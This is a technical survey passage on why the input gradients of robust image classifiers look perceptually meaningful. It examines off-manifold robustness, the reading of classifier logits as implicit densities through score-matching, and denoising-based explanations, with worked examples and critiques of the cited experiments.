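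Bordt and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps without telling them what the maps were. When asked which part of a map looked more structured, people chose the tangent part in 580 of 600 cases and never chose the perpendicular part. Between two complete maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger fraction by 315 to 143, although the average fractions were only 0.38 and 0.32. On CIFAR-10, people preferred gradients multiplied by the image to plain gradients, but this is weaker evidence because the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph.

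A random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore think that a good explanation must lie in the tangent space, but that this is not sufficient to make an explanation good.

They also proved that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee tangent gradients. In their example, the data lie on a curve, about half of which runs parallel to the first coordinate axis and the rest perpendicular to it. The class is the sign of the first coordinate. A network that depends only on this coordinate makes no errors, but its gradient is perpendicular to the curve on about half of the data. Its decision boundary also has the widest margin of any flat boundary, so a wide margin doesn't guarantee tangent gradients either.

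### Off-manifold robustness and the direction of the gradient

Srinivas and colleagues compare a network's response to noise with its response to the part of that noise that leaves the manifold. Let $f$ be one of the network's outputs, $u$ random noise, and $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$ the part of the noise perpendicular to the tangent space. The network has relative off-manifold robustness $\rho_1$ if

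$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho_1.$$

It has on-manifold gradient alignment $\rho_2$ if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2.$$

The second ratio is the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. Smaller values are better in both cases.

For very faint Gaussian noise, the two ratios are equal. A Taylor expansion gives $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)^\top u$, with an error that shrinks faster than the noise. If each entry of $u$ is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

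$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f^\top u)^2\right] = \nabla f^\top\, \mathbb{E}[u u^\top]\, \nabla f = \sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2.$$

The covariance of $u_{\text{off}}$ is $\sigma^2 P_x^\perp$, so the same calculation gives $\sigma^2 \|P_x^\perp \nabla f\|^2$ for the off-manifold noise. Dividing one by the other cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second ratio.

For example, suppose all the data lie on the $x_1$-axis and the gradient is $(1, 3)$. The squared gradient norm is $1 + 9 = 10$, and nine tenths of it comes from the off-manifold direction $x_2$. The mean squared change in the output is $10\sigma^2$ under noise in both directions and $9\sigma^2$ under noise in $x_2$ alone, which is the same fraction. If training reduced the gradient to $(1, 0.3)$, both fractions would fall to about 0.08.

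Neither ratio depends on the gradient's overall size. A gradient of $(1000, 300)$ has the same ratios as $(1, 0.3)$, but with the larger gradient, a tiny step along the axis would greatly change the output. A network can therefore have good relative off-manifold robustness and very poor adversarial robustness. The equality may also fail for larger noise, which can reach places where the network behaves differently or where a curved manifold bends back towards the image.

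### What the ideal classifier ignores

Srinivas and colleagues next work out the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier. They first add a little noise to the data, since the class probabilities are otherwise undefined in regions where no images occur. The gradient for class $i$ is the score of that class minus the score of images in general, which is the average of all the class scores weighted by the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$. Anything that all the class scores have in common therefore cancels.

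Each class's score can have a large component pointing back towards the manifold, because images quickly become less probable away from it. Bordt and colleagues show that if the density falls off with distance in the same way for every class, this shared component cancels, and the ideal classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space.

Some directions in the tangent space are also irrelevant to the class, such as changes to a background unrelated to the animal in front of it. Srinivas and colleagues call the relevant part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor. They assume that a binary mask $m(x)$ can separate the two pixel by pixel. The distractor, $x \odot (1 - m(x))$, must be statistically independent of the class, and the mask must keep as few pixels as possible. According to their theorem, the distractor's part of the score is the same for every class, so it also cancels.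 The gradient then lies on what they call the signal manifold. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on this manifold.

Many datasets have no useful mask. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal and the background is empty. In a large dataset with many classes, almost any background contains some information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge both cases and suggest that a definition based on directions instead of pixels might work better. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) relies on the same kind of decomposition and proposes the masks as the correct answers for testing saliency maps.

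The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than independence from the class. Suppose a classifier judges whether fruit is ripe by its colour, under lamps of varying colour. The wall behind the fruit is independent of ripeness, but it reveals the colour of the lamp. The best classifier uses the wall to correct the colour of the fruit, so its gradient is large at the wall's pixels.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical example. The class is $z = \pm 1$, and the two features are $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise. Because $x_2$ alone is independent of the class, the mask would label it a distractor. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$ classifies perfectly, and the gradient of this rule is $(1, -1)$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs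 formalization* (2024) lists gradient methods among those that assign importance to such variables. The theorem therefore holds only if the distractor is still independent of the class given the signal.

Robust training can reduce the weight of a suppressor. A second model from Wilming and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to both features, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The Bayes-optimal weights are $(0.70, -0.71)$. For an $\ell_2$ attacker of size 0.65, the formula of Dan and colleagues gives weights of $(0.95, -0.32)$ after rescaling to length 1. Robustness makes the gradient clearer here by moving it away from the Bayes-optimal one.

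### Why robust training might act mainly off the manifold

The usual robustness methods do not use the manifold. A gradient-norm penalty, for instance, treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for why these methods still affect some directions more than others.

One argument splits the penalty. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

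$$L + \lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \left(L + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2\right) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to distinguish one training image from another, so reducing that sensitivity raises the classification loss $L$. The training images do not vary in off-manifold directions, so the network can become insensitive to those directions without affecting $L$.

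The other argument concerns linear classifiers with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Each step that reduces the classification loss adds a multiple of some training image to the weights. The decay shrinks everything else, so the final weights are a weighted sum of training images. If the images lie in a subspace, so do the weights, and changing an image in a direction perpendicular to that subspace doesn't affect the classifier's output.

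A small example combines the two arguments. The training data are $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and $(-1, 0)$ with label −1. A linear classifier starts with weights $(1, 3)$ and takes 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.01 to minimize $(1 - w_1)^2 + \lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Final weights | Share of squared gradient off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 2.94) | 90% |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.41) | 17% |
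| 10 | (0.09, 0.00) | 0% |

With a moderate penalty, $w_2$ shrinks sharply, while $w_1$ barely changes because the classification loss keeps it large. A very strong penalty shrinks both, and the output for $(1, 0)$ is 0.09 instead of 1.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for a non-linear network. They train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network on data in a flat subspace. Perpendicular to the subspace, the weights never move from their random starting values. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to the data, then with high probability

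$$\|P^\perp \nabla f\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With half the neurons active and 97% of the dimensions perpendicular, this is about 0.49, however long training lasts. According to this explanation, the noise in an ordinary gradient is left over from the network's random initialization. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the leftover weights by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. Starting with smaller weights also reduces the noise. When Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights moved the boundary further away in the perpendicular directions but had almost no effect within the subspace.

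Real images don't lie in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. On curved manifolds, weights left over from initialization can't be the whole explanation. When Bordt and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their generated digits, the fraction of its gradient in the tangent space started at chance level, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. The decline didn't occur with adversarial training. The later stages of ordinary training must therefore have shifted the gradient off the manifold. This can happen because the tangent space of a curved manifold differs from image to image, so an update along the manifold at one image can point off it at another.

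The arguments also fit gradient-norm penalties better than adversarial training. The split applies exactly to a gradient-norm penalty, whereas adversarial training penalizes only the change that the attack finds. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that PGD training suppresses a network's response in the attack's direction and shifts sensitivity to other directions. This makes little difference for a single output, which to a first approximation responds only to changes along its own gradient. But a network has many internal features with their own gradients, and training the network to resist one attack doesn't necessarily make all of those features insensitive to off-manifold changes.

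Srinivas and colleagues concede that they can't rigorously explain how robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also note that the splitting argument concerns the data manifold, whereas their hypothesis concerns the signal manifold. The gap may be smaller than it seems, since sensitivity to a useless distractor doesn't reduce the classification loss either. They argue that linear classifiers give zero weight to any feature uncorrelated with the label, but the suppressor $x_2$ is a counterexample.

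### Measurements on photographs

For their main evidence, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm penalties, with Gaussian noise as in randomized smoothing, and with adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. Then they perturbed the images by a fixed amount, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output changed.

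With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the strength of robust training increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. The on-manifold response fell only at high strengths, where accuracy also dropped steeply. All three methods showed this pattern, as the splitting argument predicts.

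A classifier can respond less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it even when most of its gradient lies off the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and the estimated tangent space has only 128. Small random changes of equal size therefore have the same effect on and off the manifold when just 128/3,072, or 4%, of the squared gradient lies in the tangent space. Above that share, the response off the manifold is the smaller one.

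The estimates may also depend on the autoencoder and the images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 gradients in Bordt and colleagues' user study had an average tangent fraction of 0.27, compared with about 0.2 for random vectors. This implies a slightly larger response along the manifold, rather than a smaller one. Bordt and colleagues used a different network and classified reconstructed images, which may explain the difference.

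To measure perceptual alignment, Srinivas and colleagues wanted to compare each network's gradient with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Since nobody has that classifier, they compared it with the score of the data, estimated by a diffusion model. Such a model contains a denoiser $D(x, \sigma)$, which predicts the clean image behind a noisy one, and the score is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

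The score is thus a picture of the changes the denoiser would make. Srinivas and colleagues compared it with the gradient using LPIPS, which measures how similar two pictures are by comparing an image-recognition network's responses to them, and which agrees well with human judgments.

On CIFAR-10, similarity to the score rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. On full-size ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness across existing adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, networks trained to be extremely robust lost both accuracy and similarity.

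Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes of robustness. Weakly robust networks are accurate but still sensitive off the data manifold, and their gradients look noisy. "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold, and their gradients resemble the score. Excessively robust networks have also lost sensitivity along the manifold, which makes them inaccurate, and their gradients lose perceptual alignment. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should not make a network more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that benchmarks should measure robustness on and off the manifold separately.

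The definition of relative off-manifold robustness doesn't explain the decline in the excessive regime, since in the two-weight example the strongest penalty gives a gradient that lies entirely on the manifold. A deep network might instead lose finer distinctions between classes, leaving a gradient that is tangent to the manifold but uninformative. The peak also differs from the results of Kim and colleagues, whose pixel rankings mostly kept improving as the attacker got stronger. Ranking pixels by importance and resembling the score are different tests, so a gradient can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

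To test the role of distractors, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. The letter was the same in every image, so it contained no information about the class. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared the network's responses. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it still. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used a similar design and found that robust networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed an uninformative block. These tests show that robust training makes networks more sensitive to signal relative to distractors when the two are independent, but they don't cover suppressors.

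### How much the explanation adds

The equivalence between off-manifold robustness and on-manifold alignment holds for any differentiable function, trained or not. It nearly restates the phenomenon, because a gradient points along the manifold if the output doesn't respond to changes in other directions. The explanation depends on two further claims, that robust training produces this insensitivity and that on-manifold gradients look meaningful to people. The CIFAR-10 measurements support the first, and the user study of Bordt and colleagues gives some support to the second.

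A change to an image can look natural without being meaningful for the class. Zaher and colleagues point out that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and that researchers have constructed them with generative models. In these examples, every pixel change is plausible, but the network's prediction changes where a person's would not. They cite off-manifold robustness as one motivation for measuring changes with a robust network. But they found that keeping images on the manifold was not enough to avoid adversarial examples, and that the measure of distance also had to be robust.

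It is also unclear how well a training set defines a manifold. Walker and colleagues argue that the manifold assumption helps only if the examples cover the manifold densely. In their sparse case, where the ideal gradient is a multiple of the training image, the examples give the classifier no structure that connects them. Such a gradient may still count as on-manifold alignment, since brightening or dimming a picture is a natural change, but it follows only one of the many tangent directions. *DeepDefense* (2025) uses this restriction as a defense, adding a training term that confines the loss gradient to the direction of the input.

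*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) applies the manifold view to model inversion, the attempt to reconstruct a classifier's training images, typically by following its gradient. It measures the angle between the loss gradient and the tangent space during inversion, and reports that the gradient frequently points away from the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) extends the manifold view to the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and relates the dimension of this set to robust accuracy. The set includes inputs far from any photograph, whereas off-manifold robustness describes a network's behavior only near natural images.

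That local definition makes it harder to explain how robust classifiers can draw. None of the arguments about the loss at training images guarantees that the gradient stays meaningful over the large distances that drawing covers.

The comparison with the score also has a weakness. The ideal classifier's gradient is a difference between scores, so whatever the classes have in common cancels out, but it remains in the score of a single class. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added up the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score of an unconditional diffusion model. Adding the same function to every logit would change this sum without changing any prediction. They repeated the experiment with the predicted class's gradient and a class-conditional diffusion model, and got similar curves. They justify using the score on the grounds that a classifier's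 logits can define a probability density over images. If they do, a high similarity could mean that the classifier has learned what natural images look like in general, and not only which changes affect the class.

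## Explanation by a density model inside the classifier

The idea that a classifier's logits define a density over images goes back to John Bridle's work around 1990. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used it to explain why input gradients have visible structure. They proposed that every softmax classifier implicitly models what the images of each class look like, and that its gradients look meaningful to the extent that this model matches the real images. Unlike the argument from off-manifold robustness, this would also explain how a classifier can be used to draw images, since following the gradient of a good density model leads to probable images.

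### Reading logits as log-densities

Take any classifier with logits $z_i(x)$ and define a joint density over images and classes:

$$p_\theta(x, i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \int e^{z_j(x)}\,dx$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. It is finite because pixel values have a limited range, but nobody can compute it for real images. Fortunately, the class probabilities don't depend on it. Dividing $p_\theta(x, i)$ by its sum over the classes cancels $Z$ and gives

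$$p_\theta(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},$$

which is the ordinary softmax. The density therefore agrees with every prediction the classifier makes. A model of this kind, which assigns unnormalized log-probabilities, is called an energy-based model, and the energy of an image in class $i$ is $-z_i(x)$.

The density of images within class $i$ is $e^{z_i(x)}$ divided by $Z$ and by the model's overall probability for the class. Neither divisor depends on the image, so both disappear when one takes the logarithm and differentiates:

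$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid i) = \nabla_x z_i(x)$$

The logit gradient is thus the score of the implicit class model. The negative loss gradient is the score of the correct class minus the score of images in general, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)$.

Raising a logit by gradient ascent means climbing towards a mode of $p_\theta(x \mid i)$, an image more probable than any close to it. To draw random samples instead, one can use Langevin dynamics, which adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ at every step of size $s$:

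$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{s}{2}\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid i) + \sqrt{s}\,\epsilon$$

Without the noise, the sampling procedure is just gradient ascent. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore regard older methods that visualize a class by maximizing its logit as biased ways of sampling from the implicit density. However, a mode of a density need not look like a typical example. The mode of a normal distribution, for instance, is its mean, and the mean of a class of photographs is a blurry image.

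The cross-entropy loss doesn't require the implicit density to be realistic, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the density without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore found even the limited structure in ordinary networks' gradients puzzling. To test whether a better density produces better gradients, they needed a way to make the density better or worse during training.

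### Score-matching

Fitting a density directly would require $Z$. Score-matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids this by fitting the score instead:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

This still contains the unknown score of the data. Expanding the square gives a term with only the data's score, which training can't change, and a cross term. Since $p_{\text{data}}\nabla \log p_{\text{data}} = \nabla p_{\text{data}}$, integration by parts moves the derivative in the cross term from the data density to the model's score. The result is

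$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\left[\operatorname{trace}\left(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\right\|_2^2\right] + \text{const}.$$

One can now estimate everything except the constant from training images. For a classifier, $z_y$ replaces $\log p_\theta$. The first term then sums the second derivatives of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel and rewards negative values, which mean that the logit curves downwards around the image. The second term penalizes the norm of that logit's gradient. A small gradient puts the training image near a flat point of the density, and downward curvature makes that point a peak.

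Both terms are necessary. Suppose the data follow a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. Without the constant, the objective is

$$-\frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{2v^2}.$$

The objective equals 0 at $v = 0.5$, −0.5 at the correct value $v = 1$, and −0.375 at $v = 2$. Minimising the gradient term alone would make the density ever flatter, and minimising the curvature term alone would make it ever narrower. Minimising their sum recovers the true variance.

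A CIFAR image has 3,072 of these second derivatives, so computing them all at every training step would be slow. Srinivas and Fleuret approximated their sum with faint Gaussian noise $v$ of variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel:

$$\operatorname{trace}\left(\nabla_x^2 z_y(x)\right) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_v\left[z_y(x + v) - z_y(x)\right]$$

In this form, the curvature term trains the network to give noisy copies of an image a lower logit than the image itself. It can't work with ReLU networks, whose logits have no curvature within each linear region, so Srinivas and Fleuret used softplus, a smooth alternative. With a finite training set, the objective also favours an infinitely sharp peak at every training image, which would send the curvature towards minus infinity. To prevent this, they added a small penalty on the square of the curvature term.

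### Four networks on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network normally, one with score-matching, and one with only a gradient-norm penalty. For the fourth, they used what they called anti-score-matching, which reverses the curvature term to reward upward curvature up to a limit.

To judge the implicit densities, they generated images by gradient ascent on a logit from random starting points. An independently trained classifier then labelled the images. The GAN-test score is the percentage of images that this classifier assigned to the intended class.

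| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The pictures from score-matching and the gradient penalty were smoother and less noisy than the others, but none were realistic. A score based on another network's classifications may be too high for such images, as with the Inception Score. Even the ordinary network scored 59.5%, whereas random labels would score about 1%.

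Srinivas and Fleuret also measured how the implicit density changes when noise is added to test images. The ratio of two densities doesn't involve $Z$, so it can be computed from the difference between two logits. On average, the ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to the originals, so an ordinary classifier is apparently a poor density model even very close to real images. Anti-score-matching made the problem worse, while score-matching and the gradient penalty both reduced it.

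The logit gradients followed the same order. Those of the score-matched and penalized networks were the most perceptually aligned, and those of the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. To compare the gradients numerically, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured the loss of accuracy. A good gradient should be smallest at pixels the network doesn't need. They measured accuracy because a change in the logit would only have tested the implicit density again. Score-matching and the penalty did best, and anti-score-matching did worst.

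That comparison could simply show that some networks tolerate altered images better than others. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove, but always tested the ordinary network on the altered images. The score-matched and penalized networks' gradients identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Both tests gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The better gradients were therefore informative about the images themselves as well as the network that produced them. This supports the density explanation, but it also makes a clean gradient less reliable evidence of how a particular network reached its decision.

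### Why the plain penalty did better

If the density explanation is right, explicit score-matching should work best, but the plain gradient penalty had the highest GAN-test score and reduced accuracy less. Srinivas and Fleuret found this surprising and did not explain it.

Poor tuning may be part of the reason. In an appendix, they tried 20 combinations of strengths for score-matching and its stabilizing term. Only two exceeded the gradient penalty's score, and seven scored below the ordinary network. The best combination had a GAN-test score of 85.6% at 75.4% accuracy, but making its stabilizing term ten times weaker reduced the score to 64.0%. They reported only one strength for the gradient penalty, so the best score-matching result had the advantage of a wider search.

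Alternatively, smoothness may matter more than density fit. The gradient penalty contains half of the score-matching objective, and a completely flat density would minimize it. The cross-entropy loss prevents this by requiring the logits to differ between classes. Anti-score-matching both worsens the density fit and makes the logits curve sharply. The four networks therefore differ in both smoothness and density fit, and the experiment can't show which improved the gradients.

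The penalty also works on a much larger scale. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) fine-tuned a transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient. The transformer kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 levels, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network. The gradients of both networks strongly resembled the input images and looked similar to each other, although neither training objective contained the curvature term of score-matching.

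This result depended on smooth units. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, its accuracy fell sharply and it gained little robustness. With smooth units, the same architecture became about as robust as with adversarial training. Srinivas and Fleuret had used softplus, a smooth unit, in all four of their networks because score-matching required it, and softplus may also have helped the network with the plain penalty.

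Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, also start from the implicit density, but they try to flatten it instead of fitting it to the data. They argue that the usual penalty smooths only the density connected with one class, so the network can remain sensitive to fragile features of other classes. Their method penalizes the score of images in general:

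$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

A flexible network could satisfy this penalty without becoming more robust, because subtracting $\log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$ from every logit makes this score zero everywhere and leaves all the predictions unchanged. Minimizing the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee the improvements that Yang and colleagues report, which must depend on how the penalty affects networks in practice.

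### Classifying noisy images

Training on noisy images provides a more direct connection between classification and density. Let $\tilde x = x + \eta$ be an image with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each pixel value. The density of a noisy image is the average of the noise density over all the clean images that could have produced it:

$$p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde x;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\,dx$$

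Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde x$ multiplies it by $(x - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ then turns the integral into an average over the possible clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. The result is Tweedie's formula,

$$\nabla_{\tilde x} \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] - \tilde x}{\sigma^2}.$$

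The average $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]$ is the denoised image with the lowest expected squared error. By the same argument, the best denoised image when the class $c$ is also known is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, c]$.

By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the optimal classifier's log-probability is the class score minus the overall score. The noisy image cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\tilde x} \log p(c \mid \tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, c] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]}{\sigma^2}.$$

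In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) propose that the gradients used in adversarial attacks show the details that a denoiser can restore only if it knows the class. They present this interpretation as new.

For example, suppose a pixel is 0.8 in every image of one class and 0.2 in every image of another, and the classes are equally common. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy value of 0.5 fits both classes equally well. The best denoised value is 0.5 without the class and 0.8 for someone who knows that it is the bright one. The gradient for the bright class is therefore

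$$\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.5^2} = 1.2.$$

The bright class has probability $1/(1 + e^{-2.4(\tilde x - 0.5)})$, and differentiating its logarithm directly at 0.5 also gives 1.2. So raising the pixel by 0.01 would increase this probability by about 1.2%, from 0.500 to 0.506.

The gradient depends strongly on the noise level. At a noisy value of 0.8, it is about 0.79 with $\sigma = 0.5$ but less than a millionth with $\sigma = 0.1$, because the pixel alone then makes the class almost certain. Halfway between the classes, the same reduction in noise raises the gradient from 1.2 to 30. The optimal classifier is therefore flat near typical images and very steep at the boundary when there is very little noise. With a lot of noise, the denoised images approach the class average and the overall average, so the gradient barely depends on the image. Ganz and colleagues used gradients from a diffusion model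 to train a classifier, and chose intermediate noise levels for this reason.

The difference can be faint even when the noise is easy to see. Thiry and Guth trained one network both to classify and to denoise CIFAR-10 images. In the example they show, with a noise standard deviation of 50 on the 255-level scale, the images denoised with and without the class looked almost identical, and they had to magnify the difference 500 times to display it.

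### What denoising explains about smoothed classifiers

If a smoothed classifier's base network learned the true class probabilities for noisy images, the smoothed probability of class $c$ would have the gradient

$$\nabla_x \hat f_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[p(c \mid x + \eta)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[x' \mid x + \eta, c] - \mathbb{E}[x' \mid x + \eta]}{\sigma^2}\right],$$

where $x'$ is the unknown clean image behind the noisy copy $x + \eta$. Each noisy copy contributes a difference between two denoised images, and the average removes details that depend on one particular sample of noise. Following the gradient therefore adds what a denoiser would expect to see in an image of class $c$.

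Knowing the class helps a denoiser only in restoring what the noise has hidden. This fits the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which faint noise led to scattered features and strong noise led to whole objects.

The formula also explains why training on noisy images can help even without averaging gradients over noisy copies. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, trained ordinary classifiers with three strengths of random noise, then generated images from them without this averaging. Cars, birds and ships were recognizable with the strongest noise, while objects were hard to make out with the weakest. The networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images, so accuracy can't explain the difference in the generated images.

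The denoising formula may help explain the success of the gradient penalty, because the penalty is related to training on noisy images. For cross-entropy and very faint noise, the noise adds roughly $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$ to the average loss, provided that the network's probabilities match the true label frequencies. The penalty would then push the network towards the optimal classifier of slightly noisy images without requiring an estimate of the curvature. But the two denoised images differ least when the noise is very faint, so this is at best a partial explanation.

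### Good probabilities with bad gradients

The formula describes the exact optimal classifier, and a real network only approximates that classifier. Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different gradients. For instance, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a log-probability changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) uses rapid oscillations of this kind to construct classifiers whose probabilities approach the true ones while the error in their gradients grows without limit.

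They also prove that smoothness prevents this. Suppose the classifier's expected cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by $\varepsilon^2$, which is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the classifier's. If the classifier and the true probabilities both satisfy certain smoothness conditions, the mean squared error of the classifier's gradient is at most of order $d\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Sahu and colleagues show that this rate cannot be improved in general. Halving the bound on the gradient error therefore requires reducing the excess cross-entropy to a quarter.

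This suggests a role for robust training that doesn't depend on explicitly fitting a density. Accuracy brings the network's probabilities close to the true ones, and smoothness keeps its gradient from oscillating around the true gradient. The argument doesn't apply to a network that is smooth but inaccurate, which is consistent with Srinivas and colleagues' finding that similarity to the score declines in excessively robust networks.

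Guided diffusion also shows that good classification doesn't guarantee good gradients. *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that the usual training objectives can leave a guiding classifier's gradients far from the true scores, and proposed a loss that matches the gradients to the scores directly. *GradCheck* (2024) compared guidance from a classifier trained on noisy images with guidance from one that was not. The noise-trained classifier's gradients kept a fairly consistent direction between denoising steps. The other classifier's gradients were almost perpendicular from one step to the next, as random vectors would be, and guidance with them gave an FID about 100 points worse.

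### Testing the link to adversarial training

The denoising formula doesn't apply to adversarial training, which uses perturbations aimed at causing errors rather than independent Gaussian noise. Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless suggested that training the implicit density through score-matching might have effects similar to adversarial training. They noted that both methods lead to aligned gradients and tend to limit the gradient norm, and that other researchers had found that training a classifier jointly as an energy-based model made it more robust. They left the proof and the experiments to others.

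Thiry and Guth's network provides a partial test, since its denoising loss is a form of score-matching. It resisted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 better than an ordinary ResNet-18, though less well than a jointly trained energy-based model. Unlike the ResNet, it also had smooth units and no biases, so the denoising loss may not account for all of the improvement. The energy-based model isn't very robust by current standards. Zhu, Ma and colleagues measured only 6.1% accuracy for it under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network under a comparable attack. Density training can thus improve robustness, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

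The explanation of PAG depends more on the reverse claim, that adversarial training improves the implicit density. Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers by evaluating the second form of Hyvärinen's objective, without its constant. They took lower values to mean a closer match to the real distribution. The value was 6.97 for an ordinary network, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one and 0.33 for the energy-based model.

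The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. A flat density has no gradient and no curvature, so it scores 0 on the objective, which is better than all three. The true density would have a negative score, like the −0.5 in the one-dimensional example. If the classifiers used ReLU units, as networks of this type usually do, the curvature term was zero almost everywhere and the test measured only the size of the logit gradient. Adversarial training certainly reduced the objective, but flattening the logits would have done the same.

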